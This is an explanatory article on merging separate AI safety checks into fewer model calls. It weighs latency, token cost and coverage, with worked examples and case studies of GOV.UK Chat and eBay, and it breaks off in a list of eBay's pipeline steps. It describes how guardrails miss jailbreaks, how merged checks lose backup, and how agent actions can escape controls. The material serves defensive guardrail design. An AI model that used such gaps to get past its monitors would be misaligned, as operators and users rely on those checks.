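# Merging Separate AI Safety Checks into One Model Call to Save Time and Money

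## Safety checks around a language model and the ways they are merged

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Companies that build chatbots, writing assistants and software agents on language models usually surround the model with safety checks, also called guardrails. These are automatic tests of the user's request, the model's answer, or an action the model is about to take, and each test applies one or more safety rules. One check may look for attempts to trick the model, another for leaked phone numbers. Every check takes some time and most cost money, so developers combine several into one, have the model that writes the answer do the checking, or leave some checks out. The amount of protection that remains depends on which checks they combine and how they combine them.

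### One request, three checks

An imaginary shop sells heaters online and runs a customer-service chatbot. A customer writes that a heater they bought in October switches itself off after ten minutes, and asks how to make it stay on.

The question goes first to a jailbreak check. A jailbreak is an attempt to trick an AI system into an inappropriate or harmful response, for instance by telling the model that its instructions no longer apply. This question is harmless, so it passes. The shop's software then fetches the order record and the heater's manual, and the answering model (the model that writes the reply to the customer) drafts an answer from them. The software runs two more checks on the draft before the customer sees it. The personal-data check looks for information such as another customer's address, which may have come with the order records. The harmful-advice check looks for suggestions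 that could injure someone, such as taping down the tilt switch that cuts the power when the heater falls over. If either check flags the draft, the software withholds it and sends a stock reply. If all three checks use language models, one answer takes four model calls, where a call is one request to a model and its response.

A check on the question can stop a bad request before the shop pays for an answer, as Arize, a company that sells monitoring software, notes in its documentation. But this check cannot catch the tip about the tape, because it runs before the model drafts an answer.

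GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for questions about public services, checks both the user's question and the draft answer. The Government Digital Service opened it to all users of the GOV.UK app in 2026. *GOV.UK Chat*, a public record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes pattern matching on the question and a further model call on the answer, which reaches the user only after it passes. Carolina Guide, a university's chatbot for questions about academic policy, also checks both. According to *Carolina Guide* (2026), the check on the draft corrects minor violations and rejects only major ones.

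### Four kinds of check and two kinds of error

The cheapest kind of check is a pattern rule, a few lines of ordinary code that search for text in a fixed format. DSIT gives the examples of treating text with an @ in the middle and no spaces as an email address, and sixteen digits in a row as a payment card number. Such rules run almost instantly, and their mistakes are easy to predict. They miss a phone number spelled out in words, and the card rule would wrongly block a shop's customers if its order numbers had sixteen digits.

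A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to return only a label or a score. If it returns a score, the developer sets a threshold above which the text counts as a violation. A judge is a language model with written instructions to decide whether a text meets stated criteria. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind does this. Developers append the text to a fixed prompt, send both to the model, and extract the verdict from its reply. They can change a judge by editing its prompt, whereas a classifier usually needs retraining. The two categories overlap. The guard model in *OpenGuardrails* (2025) is a large language model, but it returns only "safe" or "unsafe" and a confidence score based on the probability of the first token it writes, so in use it behaves like a classifier.

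The last kind, the probe, is a very small classifier that uses the answering model's internal activations, the numbers the model has already computed while processing the text. Reusing them is far cheaper than having a second model process the text again. Kramár and colleagues note that checking all traffic with a model as capable as the one that answers could double the cost.

All four kinds make the same two errors. A miss is a violation that the check lets through, and the miss rate is the share of violations it lets through. A false alarm is a harmless item that the check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. Because the two rates have different denominators, the lower rate can produce more errors. In two pilots of GOV.UK Chat, people asked about 26,500 questions, and Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports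 that the guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts. That count can include only attempts that a person or system recognised. Suppose the heater shop receives 508 attempts and 26,000 harmless questions, and its jailbreak check has a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. The check lets about 51 attempts through and blocks 260 harmless questions.

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more attempts at misuse but also wrongly turns away more customers. It is therefore hard to judge a check by its miss rate without also knowing its false-alarm rate. Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds by minimising a weighted sum of both errors, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in ordinary traffic.

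### Where the time goes

Latency is the time a user or program waits. GOV.UK Chat took 10.7 seconds on average to answer in its pilots, and satisfaction rose when the Government Digital Service simulated faster replies. An average doesn't show how slow the slowest requests are, so engineers also track p95 latency, the value that 95% of requests stay under. If the shop's p95 latency is six seconds, about one customer in twenty waits six seconds or longer.

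Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model call has two phases. In the reading phase (prefill), the model processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel. In the writing phase (decode), it produces output tokens one at a time, because each new token depends on all those before it. *The Cost of Context* (2026), a study of energy use, describes reading as a short burst in which the chip's arithmetic units run at full capacity, and writing as a long series of steps in which the chip mostly loads data from memory.

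*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (2026) notes that at ten milliseconds per token, a user receives 100 tokens a second. At that speed, a 200-token answer takes two seconds to write and a five-token verdict takes 0.05 seconds. Most of the delay from a judge that returns only a short verdict must therefore come before its first token, from queueing, network travel and reading the prompt. A judge that explains its reasoning first takes longer because it writes more tokens. OpenAI's developer guide *Latency optimization* offers the rule of thumb that halving the output may halve the latency, while halving the prompt may improve it by only 1 to 5%.

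### Four ways to save

If the shop finds its chatbot too slow or too expensive, it might merge some of its safety checks. People use "merging checks" loosely for several changes that have little in common beyond the aim of saving time or money.

**Several checks in one prompt.** The shop can replace its two calls on the draft with one merged call, whose prompt contains both the personal-data rule and the harmful-advice rule and asks for a verdict on each. The model then reads the draft once instead of twice, and the software makes one network trip instead of two. GOV.UK Chat also puts several rules in one prompt. According to its developers' documentation, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, the judge returns "False | None" for an acceptable answer, and a reply such as True with the numbers 3 and 4 when the answer breaks the third and fourth rules. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) prints a similar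 prompt, which asks for "safe" or "unsafe" on one line and a list of violated categories on the next.

OpenAI recommends putting sequential steps into a single prompt and collecting the results in named fields, which avoids extra round trips. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, by contrast, says models generally do better on complex tasks when each consideration has its own call. Both can be right, since OpenAI is writing about speed and Anthropic about quality, but neither guide gives measurements for safety checks. The GOV.UK team chose a single call in July 2024, although *Output guardrails* (2024), its record of the decision, lists lost transparency and the risk of failure from a complex prompt among the drawbacks.

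Safety checks can share a model without sharing a call. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses the same language model to check both the question and the answer, partly because one model is simpler to deploy and maintain, but it runs the checks at two separate points, each with its own prompt and verdict.

The shop can hand the jailbreak check to the answering model. It deletes the separate check, which removes the extra call, and adds a line to the answering model's instructions telling it to refuse any message that tries to change its rules. Arora (2025), in *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard*, measured 1 to 1.5 seconds of added delay from a separate guard model and asked whether applications still need one when modern models come with safety training built in. Kramár and colleagues answer that training a model to refuse harmful requests is not yet robust enough on its own.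 Anthropic likewise reports that a separate model screening the request tends to do better than one call that handles both the screening and the reply. A jailbreak that succeeds against the answering model also defeats the check, because the same model does both jobs.

Developers can also build a check into another step of the system. GOV.UK Chat has a question router, a model call that sorts messages into categories such as greetings, requests for advice and real questions, then picks a way to respond. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists protection against harmful queries among the router's purposes. The service still kept separate guardrails before and after generation, and *Carolina Guide* also combines safety rules in the answering model's prompt with checks before and after it. Adding safety instructions to the answering model's prompt costs very little,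 but problems start when those instructions replace the separate checks.

**One classifier for question and answer.** Suppose a customer asks whether it is all right to tape the tilt switch down, and the draft answer is "Yes, that should work fine." The draft looks harmless alone, so a classifier has to read it together with the question to detect the harmful advice. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call a classifier that reads both an exchange classifier. It first assesses the question alone, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the answering model writes it, with each batch read in the context of the conversation so far. In the shop, it would replace the jailbreak check and the harmful-advice check, and a separate check would still handle personal data.

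This change differs from the others because the merged check has more information than either of the checks it replaces. It also may not reduce costs. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that computing costs rose by 50% when the company replaced its separate question and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, and that the savings came from later changes to the design.

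**Checks skipped or delayed.** The shop could run the harmful-advice check on one answer in ten, or only on answers about electrical products. It could also keep every check but deliver answers without waiting for the verdicts. An asynchronous check runs during or after delivery, so it may finish too late to block the answer. Arize calls a check a guardrail if it sits in the path of the request and can block or rewrite, and an evaluator if it runs afterwards and only measures. By that definition, a harmful-advice check that returns its verdict after the customer has read the tip is an evaluator.

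The pressure to delay checks often comes from streaming, which means showing an answer while the model is still writing it. Streaming tested well with users of GOV.UK Chat, but the Government Digital Service says it would have to redesign some of its guardrails first. A check that needs the whole answer cannot approve the opening sentence before the rest is written. OpenAI suggests a compromise in which the software holds the text back briefly and checks it in chunks. The same guide describes starting the check on the question and the answering model at the same time, and cancelling the answer if the check fails. This gives up no protection, provided that no text reaches the customer and the model takes no action before the check finishes.

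### Coverage and backup

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* advises developers to treat guardrails as a layered defence, since a single one is unlikely to give enough protection. The guide's list includes a relevance classifier for off-topic questions, a filter for personal data, and a safety classifier for jailbreaks. Each of these checks covers a different danger, so the word "layered" can wrongly suggest that they back each other up. If the personal-data filter misses a leaked address, for example, nothing else on the list is likely to catch it.

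The word "layers" properly describes backup, where two or more checks can each stop the same danger. GOV.UK Chat has backup for personal data, which can appear in an answer only if two checks fail. Pattern rules reject a question that contains a card number or an email address, and DSIT considers it "very likely" that the later check on the answer will catch anything they miss.

Coverage also depends on where a check sits. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, studied controls on agents, which are models that act on other systems. They counted fifteen paths by which an agent's action can take effect, and five of these escape every arrangement they considered except monitoring inside the operating system's kernel. If the heater shop lets its chatbot issue refunds, its three checks will still cover only questions and answers, not the refund order.

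Merging harms coverage and backup in different ways. The personal-data check and the harmful-advice check hardly back each other up, so putting them in one prompt removes little backup. But the judge may do each job less well when it has two, which a developer can detect by measuring the miss rate for each danger before and after merging. Lost backup is harder to detect. Two checks for the same danger may each look mediocre in testing and still do well together if they rarely miss the same items. Once they are merged, a single mistake can let a dangerous item through. The merged check can therefore match the better of the two in every test of single checks while the system as a whole lets more through.

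Two checks can back each other up in some cases and cover different problems in others. When someone uses a jailbreak to get dangerous instructions out of the shop's chatbot, either the jailbreak check or the harmful-advice check can stop it. When someone uses a jailbreak to extract a promise of a 90% discount, only the jailbreak check applies. When a customer asks an honest question, like the one whose heater kept switching off, and the answering model gives a dangerous tip, only the harmful-advice check can help. A shop that drops the harmful-advice check because it already screens for jailbreaks loses a backup in the first case and its only defence in the last.

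## What each extra check costs in time and money

Merging checks reliably saves the heater shop money, but it saves the customer time only in some arrangements.

### How the delays add up

Suppose the jailbreak check takes 0.3 seconds, the answering model 3 seconds, the personal-data check 0.4 seconds and the harmful-advice check 0.6 seconds. If each step starts only when the previous one has finished, the customer waits for the sum, which is 4.3 seconds. Checks that start at the same moment delay the answer only by as much as the slowest one. For checks that take t₁ to tₙ seconds:

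$$T_{\text{sequence}} = t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_n \qquad\qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_n)$$

The two checks on the draft don't depend on each other's results, so the shop can run them at the same time and cut the wait to 3.9 seconds. Merging them into one call that takes 0.6 seconds gives the same wait. Merging therefore saves time compared with running the checks one after another, but on a typical request it is no faster than running them side by side.

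A merged call can even be slower than parallel calls. The time for one call is roughly

$$t = \text{overhead} + \text{reading time} + (\text{output tokens} \times \text{time per token})$$

where the overhead covers queueing and network travel. Suppose the judge explains its reasoning in 200 tokens per rule and needs ten milliseconds per token. Two parallel calls each spend 2 seconds writing, and they do so at the same time. The merged call has to write one explanation after the other, which takes 4 seconds. If the judge returns only a five-token verdict per rule, the difference shrinks to 0.05 seconds.

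### Why slow requests become more common

Suppose three checks each have a p95 latency of one second, so each takes longer than that in 5% of requests. Suppose also that they are independent, so a slow personal-data check doesn't make a slow harmful-advice check any more likely. The chance that all three finish within a second is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or 85.7%. In the other 14.3% of requests, at least one slow check holds up the answer. One customer in seven would therefore wait longer than the shop intended, even if each check met its own target. With ten checks, the share would be 40%.

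Running the checks in parallel doesn't solve this, because the customer still waits for the slowest one. To keep 95% of requests under a second, each of the three checks would have to finish within a second 98.3% of the time. A merged call would have to do so only 95% of the time, which gives it an advantage even over parallel calls, provided that the longer prompt and output don't raise its p95 latency.

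Real checks are rarely independent. If all three run on the same server, they tend to slow down together when it is busy, and if they always did, only 5% of requests would be slow. When checks run in sequence, adding their three p95 values usually overestimates the p95 of the whole sequence, since three independent checks are all slow at once in only one request in 8,000.

Pan (2026), in *The Refusal Latency Tax*, describes a team whose AI assistant answered in 1.4 seconds in tests but took a median of 3.8 seconds for real users, with a p95 latency of over 9 seconds. The team had put two checks before the answering model and two after it. When one of the later checks detected a refusal, the system rephrased the question and asked again. This is an anecdote about one unnamed team, and some of the delay probably came from these retries, which require a whole new answer. A check that triggers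 a retry delays the requests it flags by far more than its own running time.

### What the tokens cost

A company that rents a model pays for the tokens the model reads and writes. Suppose a judge has to apply n policies of P tokens each to a conversation of C tokens. Separate calls read the conversation once per policy, and a merged call reads it once in total:

$$\text{separate} = n(C + P) \qquad\qquad \text{merged} = C + nP$$

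With a 2,000-token conversation and three 300-token policies, separate calls process 6,900 tokens, about 2.4 times as many as the 2,900 in a merged call. For n policies and a conversation of C tokens, merging always saves (n − 1) × C tokens, here 4,000, because the merged call processes the conversation only once. It still has to process every policy. If the shop checked a 200-token draft against three 1,000-token policies, merging would hardly be worthwhile, since it would save only 400 tokens, reducing the total from 3,600 to 3,200.

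The ratio of 2.4 also leaves out what the judge writes. It has to produce a verdict on every rule in either arrangement, and if it reasons before each verdict, it has to produce that reasoning too. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens. OpenRouter's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, a product page for one of OpenAI's guard models, lists $0.075 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens, so writing a token costs four times as much as reading one. At those prices, the three checks cost the following amounts per million answers:

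| Output tokens per rule | Three separate calls | One merged call | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (verdict only) | $522 | $222 | 2.4 |
| 200 (short reasoning) | $698 | $398 | 1.8 |
| 500 (long reasoning) | $968 | $668 | 1.4 |

The merged call saves $300 in every row, but that is a smaller share of the total as the bill grows. Measured ratios between judging criteria one at a time and judging a whole rubric at once run from 1.56 to 2.36, within the same range. A merged judge might save more by reasoning less about each rule, but it would then be doing less checking. Prompt caching further narrows the gap between separate and merged calls by letting several calls reuse the stored computation for text they share.

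Whether $300 matters depends on volume. Merging three such checks would save about $8 over the roughly 26,500 questions in GOV.UK Chat's pilots, or $318 with a judge that costs $3 per million input tokens. In this example, the choice of judge changes the bill by a factor of 40, while merging changes it by a factor of 2.4 at most. A team using a large general-purpose model as its judge might therefore save more by trying a small guard model than by combining prompts.

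### Measured delays of single checks

In published measurements, a single check takes between about 20 milliseconds and several seconds. Much of that variation comes from how many tokens the check generates and what hardware it runs on.

Uber's guardrail, described in *Persona Guardrail*, is one of the faster checks. Its model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, and it writes a single token, allow or block. On one accelerator (a chip built for running models), the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds as the load rose from 5 to 50 requests a second. The 90th percentile was 57 to 61 milliseconds across those loads. At the heaviest load, the slowest 1% of calls took more than 104 milliseconds.

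These times leave out the network and the rest of the application. They also depend on the system storing and reusing its computation for fixed instructions, which make up about 93% of the input tokens. The system rejects prompts over 4,096 tokens, which make up 2.1% of Uber's production traffic, before they reach the model. When Uber compared candidate models, the same model had a median time of 95 milliseconds, so 19 to 25 milliseconds is best read as the time the call itself takes on a carefully tuned server.

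Few developers can match that setup. Uber also tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic over the internet, but network and serving overhead kept them from consistently meeting its target of under 100 milliseconds for 90% of calls. A developer that uses an outside provider's model as its judge incurs this overhead on every call. If its checks run in sequence, merging two of them removes one call's overhead, which may be most of the time saved when verdicts are short.

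The fastest of the five models Uber compared was a smaller one with a median latency of 81 milliseconds, 14 milliseconds less than the model Uber chose. It approved only 49% to 67% of harmless requests, depending on the test set, while the chosen model approved 99% to 100%.

*COGNIT-Guard* (Chen, 2026) measured a 322-million-parameter classifier that returns a score without writing any text. It averaged 21.77 milliseconds on a Huawei accelerator, and 95% of requests finished within 23.44 milliseconds. A simpler statistical classifier on an ordinary processor took longer, 38.91 milliseconds, mainly because it first had to split the text into words and compare it with stored examples. According to Chen, guard models that write out their verdicts take roughly 200 to 600 milliseconds.

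Hardware can matter more than the number of checks. AgentGuard's *Latency and deployment modes*, the documentation of a tool that inspects messages between agents, gives a target of checking 95% of messages within 15 milliseconds. On an ordinary CPU, the measured time was about 2 to 3 seconds per message, more than a hundred times the target. The documentation recommends that users with heavy traffic rely on pattern rules, use a GPU, or run the check asynchronously. A team that sees such delays might wrongly blame the number of checks rather than its hardware.

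tianpan.co's *The Guardrail Tax* (2026), an engineer's blog post, warns that a large judge can add hundreds of milliseconds and cost as much as the answer it checks, and that using one on both the question and the answer triples the latency budget. The warning about hundreds of milliseconds fits the measurements above. The tripling holds only if each check takes as long as the answer. Two 300-millisecond checks would add 20% to the shop's three-second answer, which is noticeable but a long way from triple. The post also counts false alarms as a cost, often the largest one, and these add up much as slow requests do. Three independent checks that each flag 1% of harmless items will together stop almost 3% of them.

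### Why a complete answer arrives late

A check on the finished draft delays the first visible word by more than its own running time. Suppose the shop's answering model needs half a second to start and then 2.5 seconds to write. If the shop ran only the jailbreak check and showed the answer as the model wrote it, the customer would see the first word after 0.8 seconds and the last after 3.3. With the two draft checks running in parallel, the whole answer appears at once after 3.9 seconds. The draft checks therefore delay the last word by 0.6 seconds and the first by 3.1.

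Doubling the length of the answer would delay the first word by another 2.5 seconds, even if the checks took no longer. Merging the two draft checks leaves most of the delay in place, because even an instant check would have to wait for the answering model to finish.

### Why agents multiply the cost

A chatbot that only answers questions needs each check once per answer. An agent takes a series of actions, and a developer who wants to stop harmful ones has to check each action before the agent carries it out. These checks can't all run in parallel because the agent has to see the result of one action before it can choose the next, so the delays add up.

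The token bill grows faster than the number of steps, because the history gets longer each time. Suppose the shop's chatbot can look up orders, arrange returns and issue refunds. The conversation begins at C tokens, every step adds d tokens, and a check with a P-token policy reads the whole history before each of k actions. The check then reads

$$k(C + P) + d\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

tokens in total. With 2,000 tokens at the start, 500 more per step, a 300-token policy and ten actions, that comes to 45,500 tokens, about 20 times as many as a single check reads. Three separate checks would read 136,500 tokens, and a merged check with all three policies would read 51,500. At $3 per million input tokens, the reading alone would cost 41 cents per task with separate checks and 15 cents with a merged one.

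Ten actions is a realistic upper limit for many agents. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports survey results in which 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% took fewer than five. If an agent stopped after five actions, each check would have to read only 16,500 tokens.

In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the delay added by a guard model with 4 billion parameters that checks each action before the agent takes it. They used AgentDojo, a set of test tasks in which agents handle things like email and bank payments while exposed to hidden instructions meant to mislead them. Each check took 599.9 milliseconds, during which the model wrote about 196 tokens. Tasks needed an average of 4.22 checks, which took 2.53 seconds in total, or 7.24% of the total task time. With the guard, the share of attacks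 that succeeded fell from 25.1% to 1.2%.

Uber's model uses roughly as many parameters per token as StepGuard, yet its calls were more than 20 times faster. Most of the difference is probably due to output length, since Uber's model generates one token and StepGuard generates 196, but the comparison is rough because the two teams measured on different systems. StepGuard's longer output includes the type of risk and an explanation of the verdict, which may help a developer work out why the guard blocked a payment. Two rival guards that Zheng and colleagues tested took about 900 milliseconds per check.

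The 7.24% increase looks small partly because the tasks were long, at about 35 seconds each. Adding the same 2.53 seconds to the heater shop's three-second answer would make the customer wait almost twice as long.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, found a much wider range. They connected six guardrails, in twelve configurations, to a simulated household robot and gave it 300 safe tasks. For each configuration, they divided the average time per task by the average time without a guardrail. The ratios ran from 0.91 to 20.40 when the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 planned the robot's actions, and from 0.96 to 4.45 when GPT-4o did.

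A ratio below 1 means that a check saved time. The configuration with the ratio of 0.91 did so partly by wrongly blocking 18% of the safe tasks, since a blocked task ends early. A developer who compares guardrails by total running time should therefore also look at their false-alarm rates.

Wang and colleagues also measured the time spent in the guardrail alone, with GPT-4o as the planner. A purely rule-based guardrail took 0.00 seconds per task, and guard models that needed one call per check took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Three designs that use general language models took 7.59, 9.72 and 22.81 seconds. The slowest, RoboSafe, reasons about every movement of the robot. It took that long even though it blocked 91% of the safe tasks, and it let through the fewest attacks.

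Early checks saved time on real attacks. When the guard model Llama Guard read only the text of the user's instruction and blocked it, the episode ended after 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot would have taken. When the same model ran only after the plan was finished, the episode took 30% to 88% of that time, because the planner had already run. For a service that receives many attacks, the time saved by checking requests can offset part of the time the check adds. For the heater shop, where nearly all questions are harmless, the saving would be tiny.

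### Who needs the time and money

Many agents don't need to respond quickly. Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 systems in pilot or full use. Of the 53 who answered a question about acceptable delay, 66% allowed minutes or longer, and 17% had set no limit. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams could let their agents work in the background, and some processed requests in hourly or overnight batches.

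This is because these agents mostly take over work that people do slowly, such as preparing insurance approvals or sorting through software faults. Teams told Pan and colleagues that an agent that takes several minutes is still ten times faster than a person. Those teams would probably not notice the 2.53 seconds that StepGuard adds. In the survey, 59.3% called delay a marginal issue and 14.8% called it a critical obstacle. The 14.8% represents only about four answers, so the exact share means little, but the interviews also suggest that delay is a minor concern for most teams.

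Five of the 20 teams did need responses in real time. Two of them built voice agents, which have to keep up with human conversation, and delay was the main difficulty for these two teams. The heater shop's chatbot is more like these cases than like an overnight batch job, because a customer is waiting for its reply. The survey is also biased on this point, because about half of the systems served the company's own employees, who may tolerate a slow tool more readily than customers do. Its questions were about delay in general, so it gives no direct evidence on how many teams merged or dropped safety checks to save time.

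A larger survey supports this. *State of Agent Engineering*, by LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, reports answers from more than 1,300 practitioners at the start of 2026. Quality was the most common barrier, named by 32%, and concern about cost had dropped. According to the software company WorkClaw's account of the survey, 20% named latency. KDnuggets' *The State of Agent Engineering Report Overview* lists the second-largest barrier as latency at small startups and security at companies with over 2,000 employees. If that pattern also holds for safety checks, small companies face the most pressure to merge them for speed, and they probably have the fewest people to test whether the merged check still works.

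The evidence on money is more mixed. Teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed called running costs negligible next to the pay of the experts their agents support, such as doctors and senior engineers. They made exceptions for high-volume work, where one team had switched to a model it could run on its own chips. But *Production is the New Prototype*, the consultancy 8th Light's notes from LangChain's 2026 conference, calls cost "a first-class engineering concern" for anyone who runs agents at scale. The notes cite Aaron Levie of the software company Box, who pointed out that a public company can't absorb a surprise $10 million AI bill mid-quarter.

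These accounts can both be right. A few cents for safety checks is negligible for a task that would otherwise take a doctor an hour. But answering a question about a heater saves the shop perhaps a few minutes of a support worker's time, and a message in a free chat service may earn nothing. Cheaper checks therefore matter most where there are many messages and each is worth little.

AI laboratories face that problem on a very large scale. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an internal model called Safety Reasoner, which reads a written policy and reasons about whether a text breaks it. In some launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computing power, or about $19 for every $100 spent on other computing. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing for safety, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks.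 Even the 16% peak is far below the doubling of costs that Kramár and colleagues warned of.

OpenAI avoids that doubling by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that Safety Reasoner should examine for subjects such as biology and self-harm, and by running some of its checks asynchronously. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, the public version of this approach. A developer with enough examples may therefore get a check that is cheaper to run and more accurate, but it would have to label the data and retrain the classifier.

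## Two documented decisions to merge checks

Few organisations publicly explain why they merged their safety checks. The GOV.UK Chat team did in 2024, and two eBay engineers did in 2026 for a system that writes documents for payment disputes. Both teams replaced separate checks with a combined one, but only the GOV.UK team put several checks into one model call.

### GOV.UK Chat's three options

In the summer of 2024 the GOV.UK team was preparing its chatbot for a live pilot. Testers who tried to make it misbehave had found problems that the team didn't think it could fix by rewriting the answering model's prompt. It decided to check every draft answer in a separate step. *Output guardrails*, its decision record of 9 July 2024, compares three ways of doing this:

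| Option | Listed advantages | Listed drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| One call per check | Transparency; flexibility, since each check could use a different model | Rate limits, token use, latency, higher cost |
| One call for all checks | Rate limits, token use, response time, lower cost | Less transparency; risk of failure from a complex prompt |
| A fine-tuned model | Accuracy, tailored responses | Extra running costs, retraining, a large training set |

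Rate limits are a provider's caps on how many calls a customer can make per minute. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on examples, which here would have been questions and answers generated by a language model. The record contains no definition of transparency, but the team presumably meant that a mistake is easier to trace when each check has its own prompt and verdict.

The team chose one call to GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship model at the time. The user would see the same general message whichever rule a draft broke. The team made this choice "in the first instance" to meet the pilot's deadline and still have time to test the whole system.

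The deadline was probably a stronger reason to reject fine-tuning than to reject separate calls. Fine-tuning needed a large training set, and the team dropped it after preliminary work on an older model, GPT-3.5. The team already had separate prompts, which it had tested and then combined into the merged prompt. The deadline might still have favoured the merged call, for example because one call is simpler to connect to the rest of the system, but the team didn't give that reason.

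### How strong the technical reasons were

The team also gave technical reasons. In its tests, merging the checks showed "good results for accuracy" and used fewer tokens, fewer calls and less time than running them separately. The record gives no figures for these results, including miss rate, false-alarm rate, number of test answers, cost and delay. It refers to a separate summary document for details.

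In its rationale, the team compared the resources that merged and separate calls used, but described the merged call's accuracy only as good. The record is therefore some evidence that merging used fewer resources, but almost none that it was as accurate as separate calls.

The record also omits whether the separate calls ran one after another or in parallel, which largely determines how much time merging saved.

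The token saving was probably modest, because these checks read a fairly short text. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens and the team has six rules of 300 tokens each. Separate calls would read 3,600 tokens and a merged call 2,100, a saving of 42%. The number of calls would fall 83%, from six to one. On these invented but plausible numbers, merging helps most with rate limits.

Rate limits, however, were not a pressing problem for the pilot. *Handling OpenAI Rate Limits within the GOV.UK Chat Application* (2024), written four weeks earlier, records that the team thought it was very unlikely to reach them because only a set number of people would have access. If it did reach them, the team planned to show an error message and ask OpenAI for a higher limit. The team's estimate may not have included calls to check the answers, because it hadn't yet decided how to check them. The team also expected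 to need a better solution for a full public launch, when making fewer calls per answer would matter more.

According to the decision record, the team had not yet assessed the merged call's accuracy or studied how the order and relative importance of the rules affected the verdicts. A judge with six rules in its prompt might apply the first more carefully than the last, or give a minor rule about tone as much weight as a rule about illegal advice. Separate calls avoid the ordering problem, and the software can determine which verdict takes priority.

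The team wanted to watch false alarms most closely because they would stop people from getting useful answers. It considered misses acceptable in a closed pilot. That is reasonable for a short test with invited users, but a public service would need a stricter standard than the one the team used to choose the design.

### What happened to the merged call

When the pilot began in November 2024, DSIT reported that the team had strengthened its guardrails after earlier tests and acknowledged that people could still jailbreak the chatbot. DSIT didn't say whether the improvements involved the merged call.

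The team kept the design after the deadline had passed. As of April 2026, *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* still describes a single call that checks the answer against all the rules and returns the numbers of those it breaks. The software then translates the numbers into names, so developers can tell whether an answer failed for its political content or for personal data. This recovers some of the transparency that the team expected to lose. Developers can also copy the prompts into a testing tool and ask the model to explain a verdict, although an explanation written afterwards may not match what led to the verdict.

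Merging still gives the team less flexibility. The team can't use a stronger model for a hard rule and a cheaper model for an easy one if both rules are checked in the same call. If it rewrites one rule, it also has to retest the others, because the judge processes them together.

The chatbot's model has also changed since the 2024 tests that favoured merging, which used OpenAI's models. The transparency record that DSIT published in October 2025 lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as the chatbot's only large language model, and its jobs include routing questions, writing answers and checking them. A newer model may handle a long list of rules better, but the team has not published a new comparison of merged and separate calls.

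The GOV.UK team merged only checks that read the same text at the same point, and kept others outside the merged call. A separate call checks the user's question for jailbreak attempts and returns pass or fail, and pattern rules screen the question for personal data. The team gives no reason in its published documents for keeping the jailbreak check separate. An obvious one is that, to stop a bad request early, the check must finish before the chatbot writes an answer, while the merged rules apply to the answer itself.

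This also limits what the pilots can show about merging. The guardrails stopped all 508 recorded jailbreak attempts, but the separate jailbreak check may have caught most or all of them before the merged call had anything to check. Government Digital Service also reports that the chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope. The merged call may have wrongly flagged some of the other 12%, but the report doesn't break them down by cause.

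The public launch makes those missing numbers more important. According to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), the chatbot launched in the GOV.UK app on 26 March 2026, and more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by mid-May. The service performed as well as in the latest pilot, and the government's AI Security Institute helped to test it before release. Those are good signs for the system as a whole, but the merged call's misses can now affect the public, and there is still no public estimate of how many it makes.

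### Slow answers despite merging

Even with the merged call, GOV.UK Chat took an average of 10.7 seconds to answer. Government Digital Service attributes this mainly to its preference for accuracy, since the newest models were more capable but slower. It doesn't report how much of that time the checks take.

The team asked 144 people to try four speeds and three response modes, and found that faster answers raise satisfaction. The participants also liked streaming. The team is considering it, but expects substantial work on the guardrails first.

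Merging probably won't reduce the work needed to support streaming. Streaming needs checks that work on unfinished answers, and the merged call reads a complete answer, just as separate calls would.

The cost argument for merging may have weakened slightly since 2024. *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025), another of the team's records, describes a software change that let the team reliably cache part of a prompt. If the team used this for its checks, separate calls could repeat the same fixed instructions more cheaply. But the record is about writing answers and doesn't mention the checks.

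### eBay's payment disputes

When a buyer disputes a card payment, perhaps because a parcel never arrived, the other side can submit a written defence with evidence such as tracking records and photographs. *Compliance-Scored Best-of-N Guardrail Orchestration* (Sundar and Morabia, 2026) describes a system at eBay that writes summaries for these defences. The summaries must follow a fixed format, avoid forbidden terms and not expose personal data.

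In the older design, a language model wrote a draft, and separate services then checked it for personal data and unacceptable content. If a draft failed, a person dealt with it or the system asked the model to try again. Sundar and Morabia give two reasons for replacing this arrangement. Delays from the services and the retries added up. Different teams also wrote slightly different versions of the same rule, such as what counts as a leak of personal data, and then had to make every correction in several places.

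The GOV.UK team doesn't list inconsistent rules among its reasons for merging, and fixing them doesn't require a merged call. Ten separate checks can use the same definition of personal data if they all read it from one settings file.

The new design puts the checks into one *service*, not one model call. A request goes through these steps:

1. The service extracts text from any images and masks personal data in the evidence.
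2. It generates several drafts in parallel.
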